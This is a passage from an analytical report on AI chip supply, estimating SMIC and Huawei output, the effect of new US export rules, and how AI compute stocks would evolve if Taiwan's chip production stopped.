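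SMIC's accounts also support the lower figure. In the third quarter of 2026 it sold 3.03 million wafers, measured in 8-inch equivalents, at an average of $1,008 each, according to the calculation in 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). If SMIC had sold 60,000 7 nm-class wafers a month at $10,000 each, they would have brought in $1.8 billion over the quarter, almost 60% of its wafer revenue, and its other wafers would have averaged $480 per 8-inch equivalent. At 20,000 a month, the others would have averaged about $850, which is much more plausible. SMIC could have sold 60,000 a month at around $5,000 each, but that is roughly half what CSET estimated TSMC charged for 7 nm in 2020, and SMIC's costs are probably higher.

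The 45,000 to 60,000 figures may still be a fair measure of the machines SMIC has installed, but not of what it produces. The calculation in the earlier section on memory gave SMIC enough wafers for 9 million H100e in 2026. At an output of 20,000 wafers a month, it would give about 3 million, before setting aside any wafers for phones.

At the lower output, Chinese designers would be short of wafers as well as memory. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call that capacity a more immediate constraint than the ability to design chips. HBM still limits the most capable chips, because domestic HBM would be enough for only 800 wafers a month, or 4% of 20,000. The wafer shortage matters more for chips with ordinary memory, such as the Ascend 950PR, and for companies behind Huawei in the queue.

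SMIC had almost no idle capacity. Its fabs ran at 97.3% of capacity in the third quarter, according to The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*. Its total capacity was 1.12 million 8-inch wafers a month, or about 496,000 12-inch wafers, so 7 nm-class lines processing 20,000 12-inch wafers a month would use about 4% of it. Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, expects a severe industry-wide capacity shortage in 2027, lasting until at least mid-2028, according to Ma (2026), *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, in the state-run *Global Times*.

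China could afford to reach 100,000 wafers a month, but it would be expensive. Another 80,000 a month would cost about $13 billion, based on CSET's 2020 figure for 7 nm capacity. SMIC spent $1.09 billion on equipment and buildings across all its processes in the third quarter and $1.83 billion in the second, according to 世界新聞網's *中芯Q3報喜 獲利4.2億美元年增1.2倍*. At that pace, the expansion would use all of SMIC's investment for more than two years, though Huawei's own spending could shorten this. Adding 500,000 more by 2030 would cost about $84 billion, and considerably more with multipatterning. It would also require scanners that only ASML and, for some layers, Japanese makers can supply today.

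### How many AI chips has Huawei produced?

Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and about 800,000 in 2025, most of them 910Cs. The next table compares these figures, from Patel and colleagues and Epoch AI, with Epoch AI's forecasts. The compute for 2024 and 2025 is calculated from the mix of chips.

| Year | Huawei chips | Huawei compute, H100e | Nvidia | Where Huawei's memory comes from |
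|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 507,000 | about 0.2 million | | Mostly foreign HBM |
| 2025 | 800,000 | about 0.6 million | 4.5 million chips | Mostly foreign HBM |
| 2026 | 1.5 million | 0.88 million | 5.9 million chips, 23 million H100e | Mixed |
| 2028 | | about 1 million | nearly 100 million H100e | Chinese HBM only |
| 2030 | | 12–18 million | | Chinese HBM only, on optimistic assumptions |

Huawei's total output from 2024 through 2026 is less than one month of Nvidia's 2026 production. Other Chinese designers add little. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of domestic AI compute, which implies around 1.1 million H100 equivalents for the whole country in 2026.

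Huawei's chip count nearly doubled in 2026, but its compute rose by only about half because the newer 950, which has smaller logic dies, provides 0.5 H100e, compared with 0.79 for the 910C. Splitting the 2026 total by memory supply shows how much of it depends on imports.

| Chip | Units | Compute, H100e | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 0.38 million | Ordinary memory, probably Chinese |
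| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | 0.12 million | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 0.34 million | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | 0.04 million | Smuggled HBM |

If SMIC made all the 950's dies, about 0.5 million H100e came from Chinese logic and memory, up from close to zero in 2025. That is equal to 2% of Nvidia's output, and three quarters of it is in chips with too little memory bandwidth to generate text quickly. SMIC's fabs also use imported scanners, so even this part of China's output is not fully domestic.

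### How does Epoch AI's estimate work, and where is it weakest?

For chips with Chinese HBM, Epoch AI starts with SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many wafers CXMT will process for HBM each month and adds a tenth for XMC. It assumes Huawei gets all of XMC's output and a share of CXMT's that falls from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028, as rivals such as Cambricon and Alibaba take more. It then converts Huawei's wafers to gigabytes, allowing for yield, divides by the memory in each chip and multiplies by the chip's compute in H100 equivalents. The method for Nvidia is similar and assumes Nvidia takes 52% of the world's HBM in 2026 and 44% later.

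Because production is growing so fast, a CXMT ramp a few months faster or slower than expected would considerably change the 2026 estimate. If CXMT ran all year at the rate forecast for the end of 2026, it would process 360,000 HBM wafers. Under Epoch AI's timing assumptions, which cut Epoch's 2026 estimate by a factor of four, only about 100,000 wafers would end up in chips completed that year.

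Half the chips in the 2026 estimate, the 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, come from a shipment plan reported in the press rather than from this model. Epoch AI checked only that CXMT makes enough ordinary memory to support the plan. The estimate's total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips, but this is weak confirmation because both figures draw on Huawei's own plans.

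Smuggling is the most speculative input, and Epoch AI calls it a scenario rather than an estimate. Epoch AI took the monthly revenue that CoAsia and Faraday published, treated sharp rises above the usual level as sales of smuggled HBM, and converted them to memory capacity at $15 per gigabyte. It assumed that Huawei got 80% of that memory, which would account for about 230,000 of the 1.5 million chips and 18% of the compute.

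The model also assumes that memory limits production through 2028. If wafers or packaging ran short first, its figures would be upper limits. But they could also be too low, because a company short of one part can redesign its product. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI's estimate exceeds a million because of the 950PR, which does not use HBM.

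The 2030 scenario is the roughest. It assumes that China processes 2 million DRAM wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM, though some analysts expect only 1.4 million wafers a month. To get from 1 million H100e in 2028 to 12–18 million in 2030, Huawei would need roughly four to six times as much memory and three times as much compute per gigabyte. The threefold gain is based on assumed specifications for the Ascend 980, due in 2029. Without that gain, the same memory would support only 4 to 6 million H100e.

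These weaknesses don't change the conclusion that Huawei is far behind. Epoch AI's range for 2026 puts Huawei's compute at no more than 6% of Nvidia's. If Huawei relied only on Chinese HBM, Nvidia's compute would remain more than 20 times Huawei's through 2028, even at the extremes of the estimates.

### Is Huawei's faster roadmap likely to raise output?

In September 2026 Huawei moved up the release dates of its next chips. The Ascend 960DT is now due in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*. It should have twice the peak compute of the 950 and 288 GB of memory. The 960PR is due in the third quarter of 2027, with a 4-bit peak of 8 PFLOPS, double the earlier plan.

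Launching the 960DT earlier would not help much while HBM is scarce. The 960DT provides about 1 H100e with 288 GB of HBM, while the 96 GB version of the 950DT provides half as much compute with a third of the memory. A given supply of HBM would therefore provide 1.5 times as much compute in the 96 GB 950DT. Huawei could narrow the difference by selling a 960DT with less memory.

The 960PR is more promising. Its 192 GB of memory delivers 2.4 TB/s, the same bandwidth per gigabyte as the 950PR, which suggests that it also uses memory other than HBM. If so, Huawei is continuing a line of chips that Epoch AI thought it would drop, and can keep adding compute for prompt processing as fast as SMIC can supply logic wafers.

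Huawei's claims about its large systems are harder to judge. According to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026), Huawei says it has deployed more than 1,000 systems of linked 910Cs. If each has 384 chips, they contain more than 384,000 in total, which fits the production estimates. Huawei also says that its Ascend 950 system is in large-scale commercial use, but Tom's Hardware points out that the version it displayed in July had 1,024 AI chips instead of the advertised maximum of 8,192. Huawei has acknowledged that it cannot produce enough to meet Chinese demand.

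### Can China make its own lithography machines?

China's own scanners can handle processes down to about 28 nm, according to heise online. Epoch AI does not expect China to build EUV machines, or SMIC to get past a 5 nm-class process by any other means, before 2030, but CSIS thought Huawei's partnership with SMIC could produce an EUV breakthrough.

State media present the progress as faster. Ma reports in the *Global Times* that in November 2026 Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, the leading Chinese scanner maker, displayed a model of a new dry lithography machine. The company claimed image quality close to that of leading foreign equivalents and more than 10 million wafers processed on customers' production lines.

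Even if the claim is accurate, SMIC is short of immersion scanners, not dry ones. Without water under the lens, the numerical aperture cannot exceed 1. By the formula above, a value of 0.93 gives a pitch of about 116 nm, compared with 80 nm with immersion. Dry machines can print the coarser layers of a 7 nm-class chip, which would free imported immersion scanners for the fine ones. The 10 million wafers represent only about six machine-years of work, because a scanner that exposes 200 wafers an hour and runs 92% of the time, the operating rate the company claims, processes 1.6 million a year.

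The Chinese designer MetaX says that its C600 processor, in mass production since May, comes from an entirely domestic manufacturing process. A Chinese fab can run its own process on ASML's scanners, so a domestic process does not necessarily mean Chinese equipment. The same *Global Times* article by Ma quotes an economist at a Chinese AI research institute who says that China's advanced manufacturing still lags behind the global leaders.

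### Will new American rules make the trial more realistic?

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes some of the ways Chinese companies still get access to foreign compute. Sellers now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that they know will give Chinese-headquartered companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, announced the rule on 15 November and said it was meant to stop companies from using data centres in other countries to get around existing controls (BIS 2026).

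National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the rule's threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak rate in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has about 15,800 units (989 × 16), so the threshold is roughly 760 H100e. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts it at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Either amount is far too small to train a leading model. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner later starts renting them to Chinese customers.

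Exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, unless the buyer is American. The rule gives foundries and packaging companies fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer falls outside the controls (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). That should make another purchase like Sophgo's harder.

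How much changes will depend on enforcement. Nvidia had already cut off about half its Asian buyers in July, according to Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental*. Beijing has threatened to retaliate, and it has previously restricted exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Three committee chairmen in Congress want to add four more chip-control bills to the annual defence legislation, according to National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China’s remote access*.

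If the rule works, Chinese developers who rented Nvidia chips abroad will have to buy domestic ones, but Huawei already cannot fill its orders. The rule does little about the older immersion scanners that SMIC uses to make domestic chips.

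## How much could factories outside China make, and how soon?

If Taiwan's factories stopped, older-node lines in the United States, South Korea and Japan could probably make 3 to 10 million H100e a year, compared with the 23 million Nvidia will produce in 2026. These chips would have to be redesigned, so they would take about two years to arrive in volume. TSMC's plant in Arizona could supply a similar amount of compute much sooner, because it already makes Nvidia's Blackwell dies. Both sources would need the same scarce packaging lines.

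### The older-node plants

In 2023 only TSMC, Samsung and Intel could make logic below 10 nm at commercial scale, according to the Hoover Institution. GlobalFoundries and Taiwan's UMC, also large foundries, had chosen not to compete below 10 nm. That leaves few plants outside Taiwan and China that work between 16 nm and 7 nm-class.

| Plants | Older nodes | 12-inch wafers a month | What they make now |
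|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, South Korea | 14, 8 and 7 nm | up to 173,000, including finer nodes (estimate) | Phone processors, console chips, HBM base dies |
| Samsung, Austin, Texas | 14 nm | no public figure | Chips for phones and other electronics |
| Intel, United States | 14 nm, Intel 7 | about 300,000, including finer nodes (estimate) | Its own PC and server processors |
| Intel, Israel and Ireland | 14 nm, Intel 7 | no public figure | The same |
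| GlobalFoundries, Malta, New York | 14 and 12 nm | about 28,000 (estimate) | Chips for networks, cars, PCs and defence |
| TSMC, Kumamoto, Japan | 16 and 12 nm | 55,000 planned, including 28 and 22 nm | Image-sensor and car chips |
| TSMC, Dresden, Germany | 16 and 12 nm | 40,000 planned, including 28 and 22 nm | Nothing yet (production due in 2027) |

The Kumamoto and Dresden figures come from TSMC's plans. The Malta figure is based on GlobalFoundries' plan to triple the site's capacity to a million wafers a year. The South Korean figure is the OECD's count of logic capacity finer than 20 nm, converted to 12-inch wafers. In the same count, the United States has capacity for 373,000 wafers a month, and most of what remains after subtracting the other American plants must be Intel's.

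How much of this capacity is 7 nm-class depends on how Intel 7, which Intel used to call 10 nm, is classified. An industry count for 2022 included it in the 10 to 22 nm band, leaving the United States with no logic capacity below 10 nm. The United States had 28% of capacity in the 10 to 22 nm band and Taiwan had 40%, according to Tom's Hardware. For AI chips, Intel 7 is dense enough to belong in the group below 10 nm.

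Few companies are adding 7 nm lines. In 2024 TSMC announced 6 and 7 nm production for a second plant in Kumamoto, but press reports have since described a switch to a finer process. Older-node capacity is therefore unlikely to grow much before a cutoff.

### What leading-edge output would survive?

TSMC's first Arizona plant matters more in case A, the loss of Taiwan, than any older-node line. TSMC planned it for 20,000 wafers a month and later said that its first two Arizona plants would together make more than 600,000 a year. The first plant runs a 4 nm-class process, and Nvidia and TSMC showed a Blackwell wafer from it in October 2025. At 49 H100e per wafer, the figure calculated earlier for a B200, the planned output would give

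20,000 × 12 × 49 = 11.8 million H100e a year

That is half of Nvidia's expected output for 2026. It is an upper limit for a plant of that size, because Apple and AMD also buy Arizona wafers and some packages fail.

Samsung has leading-edge lines in South Korea and is adding more in Texas. Chiam and colleagues report that it has won orders for two generations of Tesla's AI chips, which TSMC will also make, and joined Nvidia's data-centre supply chain. But Bajarin thinks Samsung still needs to improve yields on its newest nodes, and that its work for Tesla and Groq does not yet prove it can deliver in volume.

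Intel has less experience with outside customers. A Taipei Times editorial (2026) names yield, customer confidence and consistent delivery as its obstacles. Bajarin expects Intel's first large gains to come from packaging, because a cloud company can send Intel packaging work without trusting it to make a main processor die.

None of these lines is idle. Bajarin estimates that demand for leading-edge wafers is 110–120% of capacity. After a cutoff, AI companies would have to outbid the current users of Arizona and Samsung wafers, and whoever lost would be left with older nodes.

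### Moving a design to another factory

A chip designed for one manufacturing process must be partly redesigned for another, because each process has its own library of standard circuits, its own rules for how close wires can run, and its own tested blocks for connecting to memory and other chips. Engineers keep the description of the chip's logic but rebuild the physical layout, check its speed and power, order new masks, and test the first silicon. *Defying Moore* allows 18 months for a typical chip to go from logic description to working silicon, and calls this manageable. That is fair for a company planning a product, but less comforting for one whose supply has just ended.

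Volume production would take longer still, because a wafer spends roughly three months in the fab and a line that has never made 800 mm² dies will lose many of them at first. A reasonable guess is that large deliveries would begin about two years after the cutoff, with poor yields for some time after that. CSET's *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing* points out that one manufacturer's logic chips are not direct substitutes for another's, so buyers cannot avoid the delay by switching to another supplier's chip.

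Companies have made AI chips on all these nodes. The table gives the makers' published peak rates for 16-bit arithmetic.

| Chip | Made by | Memory | Peak rate, trillion operations a second | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 | TSMC, 12 nm | HBM | about 120 | 0.12 |
| Groq's first chip | GlobalFoundries, 14 nm | On the logic die | 188 | 0.19 |
| Nvidia A40 | Samsung, 8 nm | Graphics memory | 150 | 0.15 |
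| Google TPU v4 | TSMC, 7 nm | HBM | 275 | 0.28 |
| Nvidia A100 | TSMC, 7 nm | HBM | 312 | 0.32 |

Chips from GlobalFoundries and Samsung are the useful precedents for case A. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a paper on obstacles to advanced AI, says TSMC makes 100% of advanced AI chips. That was nearly true of the chips used to train the largest models, but Samsung also made a 14 nm AI processor with HBM for the Chinese company Baidu.

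A surviving fab could resume making a chip it has already produced, with no redesign. The A40 is the best example, because it uses ordinary graphics memory and needs neither HBM nor advanced packaging. About 86 of its 628 mm² dies fit on a wafer. If 60% of the dies worked, each wafer would yield about 8 H100e, and 20,000 wafers a month would yield 1.9 million H100e a year. The chips would be slow, with modest memory bandwidth, and suited to running small models. They could start arriving within months if Samsung still had the masks and production lines.

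### Who would lose their wafers?

Chiam and colleagues estimate that phone makers will use 437,000 of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2026, and that moving a quarter of those to AI would allow about 700,000 more Rubin processors. The gain per wafer would be far smaller on an older node.

Phone makers would be the easiest customers to displace, because people can keep their phones for another year. Car makers would be harder to displace, since a missing chip can stop an assembly line.

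Intel's 7 nm-class lines may be needed for ordinary processors, which AI servers also use. Chiam and colleagues expect the number of these processors per AI chip to rise. TSMC makes the chips of AMD, Intel's main rival in server processors, so without Taiwan, Intel would become the main source of server processors just as AI companies wanted its lines for AI chips. Outside designers also have little experience with Intel 7, because Intel built it for its own products. A large part of the 7 nm-class capacity in the United States may therefore never become available for AI chips.

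Fewer phones and PCs would at least free up some memory. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% fall in consumer shipments would release memory equal to nearly 80% of 2026 HBM demand, measured in bits. HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit, so the freed lines could meet about a quarter of that demand.

### A worked example

The OECD's figures imply a total of 547,000 wafers a month for the United States and South Korea. No public data divide that total by node, so this estimate assumes that 400,000 are on older nodes, with 100,000 of those at 7 nm-class and 300,000 at 16 to 12 nm. If AI chips got 20% of each group, that would be 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nm-class and 60,000 at 16 to 12 nm.

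For 7 nm-class wafers, the high case uses 38 H100e per wafer, the upper figure from the earlier cost estimate for a Blackwell-sized chip. The low case uses 13, half that estimate's lower figure, to allow for poor early yields. For the coarser nodes, the low case uses 5, about what V100 dies would give. The high case uses 11, which is 38 reduced by the density and speed losses in *Defying Moore*.

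| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| H100e per 7 nm-class wafer | 13 | 38 |
| H100e per 16–12 nm wafer | 5 | 11 |
| Output a year with unlimited packaging | 6.7 million | 17 million |
| Logic wafers a month that packaging outside Taiwan could handle | 18,000 | 29,000 |
| Output a year within that limit | 2.8 million | 10.3 million |
| Output a year if Arizona's 20,000 wafers go first | 0 | 4.1 million |

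Packaging capacity affects estimated output more than any assumption about the logic lines. The 80,000 logic wafers would need about 112,000 packaging wafers a month, three to four times the capacity the earlier estimate found outside Taiwan. Designers would package their best dies first, starting with Arizona's Blackwells and ending with the 16–12 nm chips. The coarser lines would therefore contribute mainly chips that need no advanced packaging, like Groq's.

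The 20% share is also large. Without Intel's lines, the same 80,000 wafers would take about 40% of Samsung and GlobalFoundries' combined capacity below 20 nm, including Samsung's most advanced nodes. An early target of 40,000 wafers would be more plausible and would still fill the packaging lines.

In Case C, all production finer than 7 nm-class stops everywhere. Arizona would produce no competing chips, but Taiwan's packaging plants and 7 nm lines would keep working. If chipmakers used, for illustration, 50,000 of Taiwan's 7 nm-class wafers a month for AI chips, they would make 16 to 23 million H100e a year once the redesigned chips were in production. The upper end would match Nvidia's 2026 output.

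However, a worldwide ban might also restrict those lines. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce international AI agreements, describes a regime that would track every new AI chip in scope from the fab to a controlled data centre and halt production at any fab that inspectors could not track. Such rules could cover a powerful 7 nm chip as easily as a 3 nm one.

### What the surviving factories would still need

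A fab with all its machines intact can still stop if it runs out of supplies. Japan is a leading source of silicon wafers, photoresists (the light-sensitive coatings used in printing circuits), package substrates and manufacturing equipment, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). An earthquake in Taiwan would not disrupt those suppliers, but a war there might, because ships to South Korea and Japan pass through the waters around Taiwan.

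Taiwanese companies supply other chipmakers as well as competing with them. They make many of the substrates under large processors, a good share of the world's silicon wafers and most AI servers. GlobalWafers, the largest Taiwanese wafer maker, also has plants in the United States, Europe, Japan and South Korea, so part of the wafer supply would survive a cutoff. Some observers believe that Samsung and Intel could not produce chips at all without Taiwanese inputs, and that replacing those inputs would take years. Neither company has published its inventory or alternative suppliers for each part, so outsiders can only guess how long their production lines would keep running.

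Lithography machines need constant service. Yadav and Reason, in a 2023 report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, write that ASML's advanced machines might not work effectively for even a day without skilled staff. ASML's engineers work beside customers outside Taiwan, so this service would continue for the surviving fabs in case A. The cutoff could help these fabs, because machines that TSMC had ordered for Taiwan would go to other buyers. Fabs making older nodes are in a better position because they can do without EUV.

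Know-how is harder to move. TSMC has about 73,000 employees, and Yadav and Reason argue that a small group of them holds unwritten knowledge that the fabs need. They think evacuating that group is more realistic than evacuating everyone, but say it would require knowing in advance who is irreplaceable and having enough time to get them out before a blockade closed. Japan and South Korea would be the nearest places to take them in.

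TSMC's history suggests that its foreign plants have relied heavily on headquarters. SemiAnalysis recounts that WaferTech, an early TSMC plant in the United States, took four years to reach normal operation, with margins 20–25% below those on the same products made in Taiwan. TSMC's Arizona plant is past that stage, since it already makes Blackwell dies, but after a cutoff it would have to solve new problems without the engineers in Taiwan. Samsung and Intel would keep their own research centres, so the Arizona plant, which has the most valuable output, would lose the most expertise.

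### Twenty months or fifteen years?

The table compares the two recovery estimates mentioned earlier, 20 months and about 15 years, with two others.

| Estimate | What would have recovered | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 20 months | Rivals' technology, compared with TSMC's | Not stated |
| 3 years | Supply of new iPhones | One missile hits a key plant in Hsinchu |
| "Years" | AI chip production at other fabs | No free capacity, and every design needs rework |
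| About 15 years | World microprocessor output, from early-2000s levels | Taiwan's plants, suppliers and engineers are all lost |

The origin of the 20-month figure is unclear, because *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* links it to a report without naming the report or describing its method. Samsung or Intel could match TSMC's best process in 20 months and still have only a small fraction of its capacity, because a new fab takes about three years to build. The figure is therefore plausible as an estimate of the technical gap, but it is little help in estimating how many chips anyone could buy.

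Tom's Hardware attributes the three-year estimate to Scott Huang, a researcher at the office that runs Taiwan's Hsinchu Science Park. It roughly matches the time needed to build a fab. It probably overstates the effect of a single strike, because TSMC has three main sites in Taiwan and makes most of its 3 nm wafers in Tainan, in the south. An earthquake that damaged one site would more likely delay a third of its output by some weeks. If every wafer in progress were ruined but the machines survived, the loss would be about 100 days of production.

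A war could do far more damage. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* lists many ways the fabs could shut down even if neither side meant to destroy them, including sabotage by staff, shortages of imported gases and parts, and remote disabling of software. It estimates that production would move to Samsung, Intel and TSMC's foreign plants over several years. That estimate comes closest to what AI buyers need to know, and its steps match the redesign and yield problems described above.

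The 15-year figure dates from 2022, before Arizona was in production. It assumes that replacing Taiwan's industry would cost trillions of dollars and that rebuilding the tools and engineering skill would take decades. The cost is no longer a strong argument. Varadarajan and colleagues expect companies to invest $2.3 trillion in wafer fabrication between 2024 and 2032, over three times what they spent in the previous ten years, and to more than triple American capacity between 2022 and 2032. Making every region self-sufficient would be a much larger task than replacing Taiwan's fabs, yet a 2021 study by the Semiconductor Industry Association and the Boston Consulting Group put its extra upfront cost at $1 trillion or more.

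The argument about suppliers and skills is stronger. TSMC plans eight to twelve facilities in the United States, but Wccftech's *Big Tech Now Sees Relying Solely on Taiwan For Their Chip Needs* warns that building a network of specialised suppliers in Arizona like Taiwan's could take years or even decades. More than half of the world's logic capacity below 20 nm is now outside Taiwan, so world output could fall to early-2000s levels only if the loss of Taiwanese inputs also shut fabs elsewhere. If those fabs kept running, the fall would be much smaller and the recovery shorter.

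If redesign takes two years and new leading-edge fabs take three to five years to reach good yields, older-node chips would be the main source of additional compute beyond Arizona and Samsung for one to three years. Packaging lines would also have to expand within that time. Given such a short period, an AI company might decide that moving a design to 7 nm was not worth the engineers, and assign them instead to a chip for Samsung's or Intel's newest process.

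## Would AI compute keep growing, or settle at a lower level?

AI compute would probably keep growing after a cutoff, but far more slowly for several years. If Taiwan's factories stopped at the end of 2026, the world's compute stock would be roughly two and a half times as large by the end of 2031, compared with almost a hundred times on the present trend, though that trend is unlikely to last. Growth would depend mostly on how much production survives for the first few years, and after that on how fast the surviving production expands, which is harder to estimate.

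### How fast does AI compute grow now?

The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, or doubling about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. In 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100, it grew about sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

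The stock grew even faster in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that it tripled and that new installations were 2.7 times those of 2024. By the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e, of which 16 million were running if, as Epoch AI assumes, chips enter use three months after sale. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a similar total of 17.1 million.

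If the stock tripled to 20 million in 2025, chipmakers sold about 13 million H100e that year. If sales grow 2.5 times in 2026, they will reach 33 million, and the stock will reach 53 million by the end of the year, before any retirements. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a graphic on chip sales, puts Nvidia's share at 65.5% in the last quarter of 2025. At that share, Nvidia's expected 23 million would imply 35 million for the whole industry, which is close to the 33 million estimate.

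Better chips account for less than half of this growth. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023, so the remaining factor of about 1.7 a year comes from higher spending. Five more years at that rate would multiply spending by 14. The five largest American buyers plan almost $700 billion of capital spending in 2026, so they would then be spending nearly $10 trillion a year, about a third of current US GDP.

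Electricity would also run short if the trend continued, reaching about 5 billion H100e by the end of 2031. At the efficiency of Nvidia's Blackwell racks, that much compute would draw 4,000 GW. Chips four times as efficient would still draw 1,000 GW, more than twice the average electricity use of the United States. The trend will therefore probably slow even without a cutoff, so measuring a cutoff's effect against the trend exaggerates the loss.

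### A model of the stock

The stock changes each year by a simple rule:

next year's stock = this year's stock × (1 − d) + new production

Here d is the share of installed compute that owners retire in a year. Production before the cutoff is P. In the first year after the cutoff it falls to a fraction f of P, and after that it multiplies by g each year. Production regains its old level after

years = ln(1/f) / ln(g)

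With f = 5% and g = 1.5, that is 3.00 / 0.405, or about 7.4 years. The table gives the result for other values.

| Surviving share of production, f | g = 1.3 | g = 1.5 | g = 2.0 | g = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11.4 years | 7.4 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 8.8 | 5.7 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| 25% | 5.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Production can regain its old output and still be below the old trend. In the last column, production grows as fast as it does now, so it stays a fixed number of years behind the trend (a level effect). In the other columns, it falls further behind every year (a growth effect).

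The stock of AI chips would change much less than production. With f = 5%, g = 1.5 and 10% of chips retired each year, the world's 53 million H100e would shrink to 46 million in 2029 and pass 53 million again in 2032, two years before production recovered. Even with no new chips, 31 million would remain after five years, more than the 20.2 million that Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* counts as operating in March 2026.

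The stock of AI compute would shrink in the first year if production didn't cover retirements. At an annual retirement rate of 10%, the world would need 5.3 million new H100e a year to keep the stock constant, or 16% of its 2026 production. It would need 8% of 2026 production at a 5% retirement rate and 32% at a 20% rate.

### The three cases, year by year

The table shows the values used for each case, with ranges in brackets. The ranges for f come from the production estimates in the earlier sections. The values for g and d are judgements, because nobody has measured either under these conditions.

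| | Production before the cutoff, H100e a year | First-year share, f | Yearly growth, g | Retired each year, d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, Taiwan stops | 33 million | 25% (10–45%) | 1.5 (1.3–2.0) | 10% (5–20%) |
| Case B, China loses foreign supply | 3.3 million | 15% (4–33%) | 2.0 (1.5–2.5) | 10% (5–20%) |
| Case C, nothing finer than 7 nm-class | 33 million | 10%, then 20%, then 60% (40–100%) | 1.3 (1.1–1.5) from the fourth year | 10% (5–20%) |

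In case A, 25% is about 8 million H100e, or 70% of what TSMC's first Arizona plant could produce if it made only AI chips. Older-node lines would add to this after about two years.

For case B, Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to China, including chips China makes itself. Applying that share to the world figures gives a Chinese stock of 5.3 million H100e, with 3.3 million added each year. The 15% is the 0.5 million H100e that Huawei can make in 2026 with both Chinese logic and Chinese memory, divided by that 3.3 million. The low end counts only chips with Chinese HBM, and the high end counts everything Chinese designers make, including chips with foreign memory.

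Case C needs a different path because redesigning chips for 7 nm takes about two years. Until then, TSMC could restart old designs such as Nvidia's A100. At TSMC's defect density, a wafer of A100s would provide about 12 H100e, so 50,000 wafers a month would provide about 7 million H100e a year, around a fifth of 2026 production. In the third year, the path reaches 60% of 2026 production, or about 20 million H100e, which is the middle of the earlier estimate for the same number of wafers carrying redesigned chips.

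| Stock at year end, million H100e | World, 2.5-fold trend | World, case A | World, case C | China, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 53 | 53 | 53 | 5.3 |
| 2027 | 130 | 56 | 51 | 5.3 |
| 2028 | 323 | 63 | 53 | 5.7 |
| 2029 | 807 | 75 | 67 | 7.2 |
| 2030 | 2,015 | 95 | 86 | 10 |
| 2031 | 5,036 | 128 | 111 | 17 |
| Range in 2031 | | 40–480 | 58–200 | 3–73 |

The ranges are wide because the low end combines every pessimistic input and the high end combines every optimistic one. Case A stays ahead of case C because Arizona keeps making Blackwell-class dies from the first day, while case C loses two years to redesign.

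In both world cases, the stock barely grows for two years, then growth speeds up. Old chips would make up a large share of the stock for much longer than usual. Epoch AI found that, at past growth rates, older generations contribute less than half of Nvidia's total compute about four years after their launch. In case A, chips sold before the cutoff would still make up half the stock in 2029, compared with 5% if the trend had continued.

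The model's fixed retirement rate probably gets the timing wrong. Nearly nine tenths of the 2026 stock would be less than two years old, so few chips would wear out soon after a cutoff, and many would wear out together later. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not subtract retirements at all, because AI hardware generally lasts several years and recent sales make up most of the stock. Chip lifespans are disputed, but if every chip lasted six years, the stock would lose 33 million H100e in 2032 alone. Case A's factories could replace them, since they would be making 63 million a year by then. With g = 1.3, they would be making only 31 million, and the stock would fall.

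### Which input matters most?

The next table starts from case A and changes one input at a time, from one end of its range to the other.

| Input changed | Stock in 2028, million H100e | Stock in 2031 | Stock in 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 128 | 807 |
| Surviving share, 10% to 45% | 51 to 79 | 70 to 205 | 334 to 1,437 |
| Yearly growth, 1.3 to 2.0 | 61 to 67 | 96 to 267 | 296 to 7,696 |
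| Retirement, 20% to 5% | 53 to 68 | 103 to 143 | 684 to 888 |

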